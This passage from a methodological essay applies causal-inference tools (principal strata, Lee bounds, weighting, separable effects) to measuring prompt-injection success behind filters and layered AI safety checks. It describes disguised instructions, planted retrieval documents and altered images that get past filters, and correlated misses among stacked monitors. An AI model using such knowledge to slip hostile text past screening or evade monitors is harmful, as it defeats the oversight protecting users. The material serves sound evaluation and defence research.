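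Testing each version separately might not reveal this. In the example, passing the filter and compliance can be independent within the plain versions and within the disguised ones, so neither has a selection gap. The dependence is between the filter's decision on one version and the model's response to the other. Robins and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical pair of studies of a drug for river blindness. An unmeasured trait, patients' willingness to accept treatment, biases the usual estimate of the natural direct effect, but no experiment that sets only the treatment and the mediator would detect the bias.

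Randomness is easier to handle for the mixed cell than for the always-passing effect, which depends on an imagined pairing of two filter runs. The mixed cell pairs a filter run with a model run. If the filter and model draw their random numbers separately, the tester can multiply each goal's probability of passing by its probability of compliance and average the products. This fails if they share a random step, such as a search that determines both whether the attack passes and which documents surround it. The tester would then have to save each search's results and run the model on them.

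### What the mixed cells describe

No ordinary attack could produce a natural effect, but Pearl argues that natural effects are useful because they describe policies that disable one route and leave the others alone. For example, a manufacturer that plans to remove its drug's headache side effect wants to know whether the drug will still work when patients take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

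In a filtered system, the mixed cells correspond to changes to the pipeline. For example, the operator might add a step that rewrites disguised text in plain language, assumed here to reproduce the plain version perfectly, although a real one would not.

| Where the operator uses the plain rewrite | End-to-end success of disguised attacks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8% |
| For the filter only, while the model reads the original | 1% |
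| For both the filter and the model | 6% |
| For the model only, after the filter has screened the original | 48% |

The same rewriting step could therefore prevent most of the successful attacks or multiply them by six, depending on where the operator puts it. A summarizer that runs after the filter might accidentally cause some of that increase. The 10% conditional rate for disguised attacks does not reflect this risk.

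Interventional effects are an alternative that doesn't require matched records. They replace each goal's own filter decision with a random draw with the same overall pass rate. In the example, a random 80% of goals would get their plain version delivered, so the mixed cell would be 48% whether or not passing and compliance were related.

The interventional indirect effect can be positive even when the disguise achieves nothing. Suppose the filter blocks every plain attack, and a disguise gets half of the goals through. The model would never obey those goals, plain or disguised, but it would obey all of the goals that stay blocked. The natural indirect effect is then zero. The interventional effect is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, because the random draw delivers attacks that the real filter always stops. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022)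 discusses criteria for measures of indirect effects and notes that interventional effects can meet them if the treatment splits into separate components, one for each route.

### Splitting the attack into two texts

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) proposed changing parts of the treatment instead of setting the mediator. The standard illustration is a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke have no effect on blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers while inhaling the other toxins. The heart attack risk under this combination is a cross-world quantity when the only options are smoking and not smoking, but a trial that included the new cigarette could measure it.

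*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to events that make the outcome impossible. In its hypothetical trial, prostate cancer kills 100 of 1,000 treated patients and 200 of 1,000 untreated ones, while other causes kill 150 treated patients and 50 untreated ones. The treatment may have protected patients from the cancer, or killed some before the cancer could. Death from another cause rules out death from prostate cancer, just as blocking an attack rules out its success. The paper therefore describes a hypothetical drug that keeps the treatment's effect on the cancer but has no effect on other causes of death, and it notes that some existing treatments come close.

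A planted document often has two such parts. One text matches the customer's question and gets the document retrieved, and another carries the instruction. The tester writes an old and a new version of each text and tries all four combinations, with these end-to-end success rates:

| | Old instruction text | New instruction text |
|---|---|---|
| Old retrieval text | 10% | 6% |
| New retrieval text | 45% | 27% |

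Replacing the retrieval text adds 35 points with the old instruction and 21 with the new one. Replacing the instruction subtracts 4 points with the old retrieval text and 18 with the new one. The total change, from 10% to 27%, is again the same in either order (35 − 18 or −4 + 21). These are the separable effects of the two texts. Each effect compares attacks that the tester can run through the whole pipeline without overriding the filter. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) identifies this as a difference from conventional mediation measures, which require an intervention on the intermediate event.

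### Isolation conditions and how to test them

It is tempting to read the 35 points as the effect of passing the filter more often, and the 18-point loss as the effect of a less persuasive instruction. This requires two conditions, adapted here from Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*:

- The instruction text doesn't affect whether the document passes.
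- The retrieval text affects success only by affecting whether the document passes.

The paper calls it full isolation when both conditions hold and partial isolation when only one does.

End-to-end rates alone can't test either condition. The rates in the table would arise if the two retrieval texts passed 20% and 90% of the time and the model obeyed the old instruction 50% of the time and the new one 30%. They would also arise if the model obeyed both instructions 50% of the time but the new instruction made the classifier block more documents, cutting the pass rates from 20% to 12% and from 90% to 54%. In that second case, the new instruction's whole effect would come from the filter.

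The tester has to record S to tell these explanations apart. If the instruction text doesn't affect passing, the pass rate will be the same for both instructions under each retrieval text. A trial could compare only these averages, which can match even when individuals respond differently. If the filter is deterministic, the tester can also check whether each goal gets the same decision with either instruction.

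To test whether the retrieval text affects the model, the tester delivers all four combinations directly to the model, in the same position and among the same neighbouring documents. If the retrieval text has no effect, compliance with a given instruction should be the same with either one. Comparing only the documents that passed the filter wouldn't show this, because different sets of goals pass with each retrieval text.

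*Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) notes that medical researchers usually accept or reject isolation conditions based on subject knowledge. A tester can check the conditions by experiment instead, and has reason to expect failures. A classifier normally takes the instruction as input along with everything else, and pages with some kinds of instruction got past the *SearchInject* defence far more often than others. The retrieval text could also affect the model directly, by making the instruction look relevant or by moving the document up the list.

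If the instruction doesn't affect passing but the retrieval text does affect the model, changing the instruction still measures only the model's response, while changing the retrieval text combines effects through the filter and the model. If the instruction affects passing and the retrieval text affects the model, the table still gives the effect of replacing each text, which may be all a tester needs. But the tester can't attribute one effect to the filter and the other to the model.

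Splitting an attack into retrieval text and an instruction can change how it works. In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) suggest testing six groups: the four combinations and the two original treatments. For attacks, this means checking that a document assembled from the old retrieval text and the old instruction does as well as the intact old attack, and likewise for the new one.

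*Conditional separable effects* also shows when a comparison of conditional rates is causal. If the instruction text doesn't affect passing, the same goals pass with either instruction. In the example with pass rates of 20% and 90%, the conditional rates of 50% and 30% under the new retrieval text both describe the same 90% of goals, so the 20-point difference is the effect of the instruction on those goals. The tester can identify those goals by running each goal only once, but couldn't identify the always-passing attacks that way.

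If full isolation holds and nothing else about the goals affects both passing and compliance, the two original attacks are enough to predict the other two cells. Robins and colleagues prove a general version of this. Here, each prediction is the pass rate of one attack multiplied by the conditional compliance rate of the other, which gives 90% × 50% = 45% and 20% × 30% = 6%. A tester with logs of only the old and new attacks can calculate these figures, then run the mixed attacks to check them. If a prediction is clearly wrong, either an isolation condition has failed or the goals that pass are unusually easy or hard.

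Not every attack can be split this way. In a disguised attack, the words that hide the instruction may also convey it. Stensrud, Young and colleagues discuss a similar problem with statins, which appear to reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol. The best separation they can suggest is a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. For disguised attacks, an evaluator can more easily separate the two effects by running the filter on one version of the attack and the model on the other.

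### Does direct delivery reproduce natural delivery?

That method assumes that the model responds to an attack the same way whether the filter let it through or the tester gave it to the model directly. Robins and Richardson likewise assume that a treatment's effect on a patient doesn't depend on whether the patient chose it or had it forced on them, or on what treatments other people received.

Direct delivery can break this assumption. The tester may put the document at the top of the list when the retriever would have ranked it seventh. Inserting it may push out a document that contradicts it, or make the context so long that the system cuts off the end, including the instruction. If several planted documents compete for places, the model's response to one may depend on which others are included.

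Filters that rewrite text are a harder case because S = 1 can mean that the model received the whole attack or, if the filter deleted suspicious sentences, only a harmless remnant. The tester should then deliver the rewritten text directly, not the original. If the filter blocked a document completely, there may be no rewritten text to deliver, and the tester has to say which text the direct-delivery rate applies to.

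Apart from the shopping-assistant results on list position, there is little evidence on how much these differences matter for attacks. A related experiment shows how a check can go wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a simulated agent task at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies from each point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position as well removed every difference.

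The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final score never changed, so it gives no estimate of how far compliance rates might be off. But it shows that consistent answers from repeated direct delivery aren't enough. The tester has to compare direct delivery with the real pipeline.

The tester can do this with attacks that pass the filter, because they can be sent either through the pipeline or directly to the model. Suppose 200 attacks pass, and the tester runs each one once by each route.

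| | Model obeys, direct delivery | Model ignores, direct delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys, natural delivery | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Model ignores, natural delivery | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Compliance is 60% with natural delivery and 65% with direct delivery. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −1 to +11, so the two methods may be equivalent, or direct delivery may overstate compliance substantially. To rule out a difference of more than a few points, a tester would need more attacks or several runs of each attack.

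Any such difference carries over into the selection gap. If the direct-delivery rate over all the attacks is 36%, the measured gap is 60 − 36 = 24 points. Under direct delivery, the model obeys 65% of the passing attacks, so selection accounts for 65 − 36 = 29 points and the change in delivery accounts for the other −5.

A model that samples its answers may respond differently to the same input, so the 40 attacks with different outcomes need a baseline, which the tester can get by running the natural pipeline twice. If the two runs also disagree on about 40 attacks, the disagreement in the table is probably ordinary randomness. If they disagree on only five, direct delivery is changing the response to many individual attacks, even though the average barely moves. This would matter for the mixed cells, which rely on matching the filter's decision and the model's response for each goal.

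Agreement on the passing attacks doesn't guarantee agreement on the blocked ones. Blocked documents may be longer and more likely to be truncated, or so unlike the customer's question that they look out of place in any list. The tester can extend the check by loosening the filter slightly, so that some attacks just beyond the old cut-off pass and can be delivered both ways. For attacks far beyond the cut-off, the tester would have to loosen the filter so much that the documents around the attack might change too, and natural delivery would no longer be a fixed standard for comparison.

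## What can be learned when blocked attacks cannot be replayed?

The checks in the last two sections require sending blocked attacks again, either through another filter or directly to the model. This is often impossible. The operator of a live system may keep only the inputs that reached the model. An outside tester can't switch off a commercial service's filter and may not see which attacks it stopped. A live comparison of two filters usually sends each attack to only one of them.

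| Situation | What the records contain | What they identify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production log of delivered inputs | Passing attacks and the model's responses | Conditional compliance rate | How many attacks the filter blocked, and which |
| Closed service | Attempted attacks and final outcomes | End-to-end success rate | Whether each attack reached the model |
| Live test with separate arms | Attempts, passes and responses in each arm | Both rates for each arm | What each attack would have done in the other arm |

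None of these records is enough to determine the direct-delivery compliance rate, but they can restrict it to a range. Assumptions about the blocked attacks can narrow that range or reduce it to one number. The 1,000-attack example is a good test of these methods because model A's direct-delivery compliance rate is known to be 35%.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method, associated with the economist Charles Manski, assumes nothing about the missing outcomes and fills them in with the most extreme values. Filter 1 passes 450 of the 1,000 attacks, and A obeys 70 of those. If A would obey none of the 550 blocked attacks, the direct-delivery rate is 7%. If A would obey all of them, it is 62%. In symbols,

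P(S = 1 and Y = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(S = 1 and Y = 1) + P(S = 0).

The range is as wide as the share of attacks that the filter blocks, here 55 percentage points, and collecting more attacks doesn't narrow it. Subtracting both ends from the conditional rate of 15.6% puts the selection gap between −46 and +9 points, so we can't tell from the log whether the gap is positive or negative. We also can't rank the models, because model B's range of 13% to 68% overlaps this one.

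A classifier that blocks 5% of attacks would leave a range only 5 points wide, while filter 2, which blocks 90%, leaves a range from 3.5% to 93.5%. The bounds are therefore much more useful for lenient classifiers than for most retrievers. ProtectAI-v2, one of the detectors in *Confidently Wrong*, falls in between. The attacks it let through would have shown only that the 7B model's direct-delivery rate was between 26% and 58%, and the measured rate was 41%.

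Even this calculation requires the number of blocked attacks, which a log of delivered inputs doesn't contain. A counter on the filter may not give that number either, because it may also count harmless documents that the filter blocked. If the operator knew only that filter 1 had blocked between 300 and 1,000 attacks, the range would widen to 5% to 74%. On a closed service that doesn't reveal which attacks passed, an end-to-end rate of 7% shows only that the conditional and direct-delivery rates are each at least 7%.

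### Weighting the passing attacks

Inverse probability weighting uses each passing attack to represent similar attacks that the filter blocked. The weight is 1 divided by the probability of passing. Filter 1 passes 10% of plain attacks and 80% of disguised ones, so the weights are 10 and 1.25. A obeys 30 of the passing plain attacks and 40 of the passing disguised ones, which gives

(30 × 10 + 40 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 35%.

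This answer is right under two assumptions. Among attacks of the same type, whether an attack passes the filter must be unrelated to whether the model would comply with it, and some attacks of every type must pass. The tester also has to know how many attacks of each type reached the filter.

The first assumption fails in the earlier variant where A obeyed 40, rather than 30, of the 50 plain attacks that passed the filter. Weighting then gives 45%, but the true rate is still 35%. The weighted rate is therefore 10 points too high, while the unweighted rate of 17.8% is about 17 points too low.

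When the filter is deterministic, the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Given the full text of an attack and its setting, the probability of passing is either 0 or 1. As a tester sorts attacks into more exactly described types, more of those types never pass. The tester therefore has to leave out some of the features the filter uses and assume that they don't affect compliance.

Suppose a third filter blocks every plain attack and passes 80% of disguised ones. The weight for a plain attack is then undefined, because it would be 1 divided by 0. Weighting only the disguised attacks correctly gives A's compliance rate on those attacks, 10%. Its compliance with plain attacks, the other half of the collection, could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 5% and 55%. The worst-case bounds for this filter are 4% and 64%, so the weighting assumption narrows the range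 only from 60 points to 50.

The problem is milder when a filter rarely passes attacks of some type. In the original example, 50 plain attacks account for half the total weight, and the 95% confidence interval around 35% is about ±7 points. If filter 1 passed only 1% of plain attacks, five attacks would account for that half, and the interval would be roughly ±21 points.

### Trimming when each arm gets different attacks

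Suppose a live test sends a random half of incoming attacks to filter 1 and the other half to filter 2, with model A behind both. Filter 1 passes 45% of its attacks, and A complies with 15.6% of those. Filter 2 passes 10%, and A complies with 35% of those. The tester wants to know the filter's effect on A's compliance among attacks that would pass either filter, but no attack was tested on both.

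The economist David Lee proposed a method for this kind of problem in 2009. A typical use is estimating the effect of job training on wages, which a researcher can observe only for people who have jobs. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes its target as the average effect among people whose outcome would be observable with or without the treatment. These people correspond to the always-passing attacks.

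The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that any attack that passes filter 2 would also pass filter 1. Under this assumption, only always-passing attacks get through filter 2, so A obeys 35% of them when filter 2 is in place. They make up 10/45, or 22.2%, of the attacks that pass filter 1.

Of every 1,000 attacks, 450 pass filter 1, and 100 of those are always-passing attacks. A obeys 70 of the 450 and ignores 380. The 100 could include all 70 obeyed attacks or none of them, so A's compliance with the always-passing attacks under filter 1 is between 0% and 70%. The effect of changing the filter, which is actually zero, could therefore be anywhere from 35 − 70 = −35 points to 35 − 0 = +35 points.

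In general, let c be the conditional compliance rate under the more lenient filter, and let q be the fraction of attacks passing that filter that are always-passing. The compliance rate among always-passing attacks under that filter is then between max(0, 1 − (1 − c)/q) and min(1, c/q). The bounds tighten as q approaches 1. If filter 2 passed 40% of attacks instead of 10%, q would be 89%, and the range would shrink from 0–70% to 5–17.5%.

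Recording the type of each attack can also help. Both filters pass 10% of plain attacks, so under monotonicity every plain attack that passes filter 1 is always-passing, and A obeys exactly 60% of them. Only A's compliance rate on the always-passing disguised attacks remains uncertain, and it lies between 0 and 80%. Half of the always-passing attacks are plain and half are disguised, so the range for A's overall compliance rate on them becomes 30–70%, and the effect lies between −35 and +5 points.

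The method extends to more than two filters. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) shows that, under a generalized form of monotonicity, the share of cases selected at every treatment value equals the lowest selection rate. If an operator tried one classifier at thresholds that passed 45%, 30% and 10% of attacks, 10% of the attacks would pass at all three thresholds.

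Monotonicity is less safe to assume when one classifier replaces another, and Lee bounds may miss the true effect even if the assumption is nearly true. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which monotonicity fails and the true effect is zero, but the Lee bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46.

The same thing can happen with filters. Suppose the old filter passes 450 attacks, of which A obeys 70, and a new one passes 400, of which A obeys 100. The bounds put the effect between +7.5 and +20 points, which suggests that the new filter makes A more compliant. But the two filters might share only 350 attacks, of which A obeys 55 under either filter, so the true effect would be zero. The new filter would then also pass 50 attacks that the old one blocked, and A might obey 45 of them. Those 50 attacks, only 5% of all attempts, would have produced the false result.

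If we don't assume monotonicity, pass rates of 45% and 10% are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 10% of attacks passing both filters. If no attack passes both, the always-passing effect is undefined and can't be bounded. Two filters with pass rates of 80% and 70% would avoid this problem, since at least half of attacks must pass both.

### Assumptions that give a single number

With stronger assumptions, a researcher can get a single estimate instead of a range. *In defense of MAR over latent ignorability (or latent MAR)* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two common ways to identify effects within principal strata. The first, principal ignorability, assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes, whichever stratum they belong to. For the live test, this means that under filter 1, A is as likely to obey an always-passing attack as an old-only attack of the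 same type.

In filter 2's log, half of the always-passing attacks are plain and half are disguised. Applying filter 1's rates of 60% for plain attacks and 10% for disguised ones gives 35%. The rate under filter 2 is also 35%, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The assumption would fail if the disguised attacks that survive both filters were subtler than the rest and A understood them less often.

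The second approach treats the random assignment to a filter as an instrumental variable. It assumes an exclusion restriction, that the filter affects compliance only by deciding whether an attack arrives. Switching from filter 1 to filter 2 lowers the pass rate by 35 points and the end-to-end success rate by 3.5 points. Under monotonicity, A's compliance with the old-only attacks, which only the new filter stops, must be 3.5/35 = 10%, which is correct. An operator can use this to learn what share of those attacks would have worked. The approach can't test whether the filter changes A's response to always-passing attacks, because the exclusion restriction assumes that the filter doesn't. A filter that also changes the surrounding documents may violate the restriction.

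James Heckman's 1979 selection model instead assumes a particular statistical relationship between the two stages. In a version for yes-or-no outcomes, each attack has two hidden scores, u and v. The attack passes the filter if u exceeds one cut-off, and the language model complies if v exceeds another. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

The log from filter 1 alone is consistent with any value of ρ. A value of 0 gives a direct-delivery rate of 15.6%, and −0.58 gives 35%. As ρ goes from +1 to −1, the rate spans the worst-case range from 7% to 62%. To estimate ρ credibly, a tester needs something that changes whether attacks pass the filter without changing compliance, such as a filter threshold that the operator varies at random.

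Even then, the assumed form can be badly wrong. Suppose a tester treats filters 1 and 2 as a lenient and a strict threshold on one score. A obeys 35% of the 100 highest-scoring attacks and 10% of the next 350. Under the assumed normal distribution, compliance must keep falling as the score falls, so the fitted rate for the remaining 550 must be below 10%, and the estimated direct-delivery rate below 12.5%. A actually obeys 51% of those 550, because most of them are plain attacks. The assumed form would fit the observed rates exactly, so the tester would see no sign of the error.

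Sensitivity analysis makes the unknown explicit instead of estimating it. Let k be the compliance rate among blocked attacks divided by the rate among passing ones. For filter 1,

direct-delivery rate = 7% + 55% × k × 15.6%.

If k is 1, the result is 15.6%. A tester who thinks k lies between 0.5 and 2 would report a range of 11% to 24%, which excludes the true rate because k is 3.3.

The published measurements imply widely different values of k. In the jailbreak tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, results for the filter that flags unusual text imply a k of about 3 to 5 on Llama-2, while those for the probe imply less than 1/20. A range wide enough to include both would put the direct-delivery rate between 7% and 50%, which is not much narrower than the worst-case bounds. To narrow it further, a tester needs evidence about the particular filter and model, such as replays of blocked attacks on a similar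 system.

### The dispute over police stops

Social scientists have argued over a similar problem in police records. Researchers use records of stops to study whether officers use force more readily against minority civilians. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that race may already have influenced whom officers stopped.

In their example, officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. The stopped white civilians then pose a greater threat on average, so officers use force against a larger share of them. A researcher who compares the two groups of stops would wrongly find bias against white people.

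Principal strata group police encounters by whether officers would stop a white civilian, a minority civilian, both or neither in the same situation. Stops of minority civilians include some that would have happened regardless of race and others that happened only because of race. Controlling for recorded circumstances may not separate the two, because the records omit things such as the officer's suspicion.

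The correction can be large. Using New York data, Knox and colleagues estimated that 39% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were due to discrimination, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignored bias in whom police stop. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the parameter for this bias, so the exact figures should be read with caution.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that selection at one stage doesn't rule out every study of a later stage. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The prosecutor learns a person's race from the case file, after the arrest. A researcher can therefore ask how changing the race in the file would affect the charging decision among people who were arrested, even if the arrests were discriminatory.

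A researcher can identify this effect from arrest records alone if two conditions hold. The first, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded features, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. This condition would fail if prosecutors saw witness statements that the researcher lacked, and such statements were more common for one group. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case includes people of both races. The researcher can then compare charging rates between races within each kind of case and average the differences.

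Much of the disagreement is about which effect to estimate. Knox and colleagues focus on the effect of race on the whole encounter, including the stop itself. They also discuss an effect among people who were stopped, but consider the assumption it needs untenable for police records. Gaebler and colleagues describe that effect as equivalent in notation to the one they use themselves. They accept that the use of force is a hard case, because the same officer often decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to imagine changing the person's perceived race between the two decisions.

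Comparing two models behind a fixed filter resembles the prosecutor's case, because the filter selects attacks before either model is involved. Suppose a router sends 40 plain and 40 disguised passing attacks to model A, and the other 10 plain and 360 disguised ones to model B. A obeys 28 of 80 (35%) and B obeys 110 of 370 (30%), so A looks more compliant. Comparing the models within each attack type and averaging over all 450 passing attacks gives 15.6% for A and 28.9% for B. The difference between these rates is the correct effect among passing attacks if, apart from attack type, the router used nothing that affects compliance. Random routing would satisfy that condition.

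Comparing two attack methods is closer to the problem of police stops, because an attack's wording can affect both whether the filter blocks it and how the model responds. A model that ranks its own search results both selects the attacks it sees and responds to them, much as a police officer makes both decisions in a stop. In either case, controlling for recorded features of the attacks that pass the filter may not be enough.

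Knox and colleagues also show that researchers can identify the effect of race over all encounters if they know how many encounters there were with each group in each set of circumstances. This works because, by assumption, officers use no force without a recorded stop. The same argument applies to attacks, since a blocked attack can't succeed. In the example with two wordings of each goal, the disguised versions succeed 50 percentage points less often among attacks that pass the filter, but 2 points more often when all attempts are counted, including blocked ones.

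One of their assumptions is harder to apply to the live test. They argue that officers are at least as likely to use force in encounters serious enough to always lead to a stop as in discretionary ones. The equivalent here would be that A obeys always-passing attacks at least as often as old-only ones. Assuming this would raise the lower limit under filter 1 from 0 to 15.6% and narrow the range for the effect to between −35 and +19.4 points. The assumption holds in this example, but real filters can remove either the attacks a model obeys more often or those it obeys less often, so a tester would need a specific reason to make it.

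### Errors in the record of passage

All these methods assume that the tester knows which attacks reached the model, or at least how many. On a closed service, the tester may have to infer this from what the service displays. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of this kind, looked for such information in AI services that search the web and cite sources. They wanted a list of all the sources a service had used to write its answer, including those it didn't cite.

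In the captured ChatGPT responses, a field called "search_results" held 1,481 web addresses, but only 5 of the 604 cited addresses were among them. On Perplexity and Gemini, every source in the longer list was also cited, so the researchers could not use the list to identify sources that the model had read and ignored. They withdrew a planned study that had treated the Perplexity field as a record of retrieval.

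A tester who hosts the test page can also check the server log, which records when the service fetches the page. Mehri and colleagues caution that some services don't fetch pages while answering, and that fetching a page doesn't prove that the service used it.

Missing some of the delivered attacks makes the product of the stage rates too low. Let R be 1 if the record shows that an attack passed. Mehri and colleagues prove an identity that, in the present notation, is

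P(R = 1) × P(Y = 1 given R = 1) = P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 and R = 0).

The last term is the share of attacks that succeeded without a record of passing. Suppose the log behind filter 1 misses 90 of the 450 deliveries, including 20 of the 70 successes. The recorded pass rate is then 36%, and the recorded conditional rate is 50/360, or 13.9%. Their product is 5%, while the true end-to-end rate is 7%. A tester who divided all 70 successes by the 360 recorded deliveries would get the right product but overstate the conditional rate at 19.4%.

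Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem with 15,960 attack runs on AI agents. They searched each transcript for the first message that contained the injected content. This worked much better for attacks in responses from online services than for attacks in local files, memory or tool descriptions.

| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Runs with a located exposure | 96.65% | 69.31% |
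| Unsafe action, among runs with a located exposure | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| Product of the two rates | 56.5% | 45.6% |
| Unsafe action, among all runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |

The product is 1.3 points below the overall rate for service responses and 10.9 points below it for local sources. Local sources look more dangerous than service responses by the conditional rate, much less dangerous by the product, and about equally dangerous by the overall rate. Of the local-source runs where the search found no exposure, 35% still ended in an unsafe action. Either the search missed the attack in those runs, or the benchmark counted unsafe actions that the attack hadn't caused.

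Worst-case bounds show how much the missing records matter. If every located exposure is genuine, the conditional rate for local sources is between 51% and 70%. It is 70% if, among the unlocated runs, the agent saw the attack only in those that ended in an unsafe action, and 51% if it saw the attack only in the others. The range for service responses, 57% to 59%, falls inside the range for local sources, so the data don't show which source is more dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had required a recovery rate of at least 70% in each class, and they declared the comparison non-evaluable when local sources narrowly missed that threshold.

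A record can also overstate how many attacks were delivered. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one false document for each of 100 questions in a shared collection. Its retrieval measure counts a hit if any planted document appears in the results, even one written for a different question. On one set of questions, measured retrieval was 100% with all four retrievers tested, while end-to-end success ranged from 68% to 79%.

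This kind of error makes the pass rate too high and the conditional rate too low, but their product is still correct as long as the recorded attacks include every successful one. If the right document had reached the model for only 85 of the 100 questions and 68 attacks had succeeded, the conditional rate would be 80% instead of 68%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't specific to the target question.

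### Runs without a usable outcome

Sometimes an attack reaches the model but the tester can't score the result. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested whether an altered product image could make a shopping agent choose that product out of five. Some runs ended without a clear choice, for example because the agent kept scrolling to look at more products. The main results exclude these runs as invalid.

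Excluding cases with missing outcomes is harmless if the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that after accounting for recorded features, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Some researchers use a version of this assumption that also accounts for the principal stratum, which is partly unobservable. Nguyen finds that this version is harder to satisfy, although it looks weaker, and recommends the ordinary one. Seip and Hein assume neither. For the model Kimi-VL under one group of prompts, 23.4% of runs with the original image were invalid, compared with 5.8% of runs with the altered image, so the image seems to affect which outcomes are missing.

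They report worst-case bounds instead. If r is the share of valid runs and p is the success rate among them, the overall rate lies between r × p, if every invalid run counts as a failure, and r × p + (1 − r), if every one counts as a success. For Kimi-VL under those prompts, the agent chose the product in 14.4–37.9% of runs with the original image and 91.0–96.8% with the altered one. These ranges don't overlap, so the attack worked regardless of how the invalid runs would have turned out.

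With the same prompts, another model, EvoCUA, had invalid results in 38.4% of the original runs and 30.0% of the altered ones. Among valid runs, the altered image raised the selection rate from 21.3% to 70.6%, a difference of 49 points. The worst-case ranges are 12.5–50.9% for the original image and 51.0–81.0% for the altered one, so the true difference could be as small as 0.1 points, before allowing for sampling error.

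## Can stage rates be multiplied when attackers adapt to the filter?

Multiplying a filter's pass rate by a compliance rate from another experiment gives only a forecast of the end-to-end success rate. The forecast can be wrong because the filter tends to pass attacks that the model is unusually likely, or unlikely, to obey. It can also be wrong because attackers change their text when they face a different filter.

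### The correlation that a product leaves out

Let p₁ be the share of attacks that pass the filter and p₂ the direct-delivery compliance rate for the same attacks. Then

P(S = 1 and Y(1) = 1) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between passing and compliance. The last term is the covariance that determines the selection gap, so multiplying p₁ by p₂ amounts to assuming that there is no gap.

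Filter 1 passes 45% of attacks and model A obeys 35% under direct delivery, which gives a product of 15.75%. The correlation ρ between passing the filter and being obeyed is −0.37. Multiplying it by the two outcomes' standard deviations, whose product is 0.237, gives a correction of −8.75 percentage points, so the true end-to-end rate is 7%. Suppose another filter reverses filter 1's pass rates, passing 80% of plain attacks and 10% of disguised ones. It also passes 45% overall, but ρ is +0.37, so the end-to-end rate is 15.75 + 8.75 = 24.5%. Multiplying the stage rates gives 15.75% for both filters, although 3.5 times as many attacks succeed with the second.

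If the two rates were measured on different attacks, ρ can't be calculated, and the error can be even larger. In the earlier example with two wordings of each goal, multiplying one wording's pass rate by the other's compliance rate gave 1% or 48%, while the real end-to-end rates were 6% and 8%.

The formula also applies to two filters in a row, with p₂ as the second filter's pass rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual argument for layered defences as multiplying the layers' miss rates, which requires the layers to fail independently. When each layer misses few attacks, the product is tiny, and even a moderate correlation between their failures can make the share of attacks that both miss far larger.

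*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests whether safety checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. These checks examine what an agent is about to do, so they run after the model instead of before it, but the same arithmetic applies. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, a correlation of 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence, but that is only seven actions, and Yang doesn't claim to have established independence.

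Improving one layer may also reduce joint misses by less than multiplying the stage rates would predict. Extra rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but the rules combined with any three of the four judges missed exactly the same actions as before, because those judges already caught everything the new rules added. Multiplying the rates would have predicted a fifth fewer joint misses.

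### CivicShield's multiplied estimates

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and estimates how often an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation would get past four of the layers.

| Layer | Estimated share of attacks that get past it |
|---|---|
| Filter that classifies the user's intent | 30% |
| Tracking of risk across the conversation | 15% |
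| Detection of unusual behaviour | 20% |
| Human review | 5% |
| All four, if independent | 0.045% |

The four rates are estimates informed by the literature, not measurements on one set of attacks. Patil acknowledges that the first three layers all depend on interpreting language, so an attack that fools one may fool the others, and offers a correction:

combined rate = (product of the four rates)^(1 − r) × (weakest layer's rate)^r.

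Here r is an assumed degree of correlation between 0 and 1, not the ρ of the identity above. For r = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the paper gives combined rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, but its formula, with 30% for the weakest layer, gives 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%.

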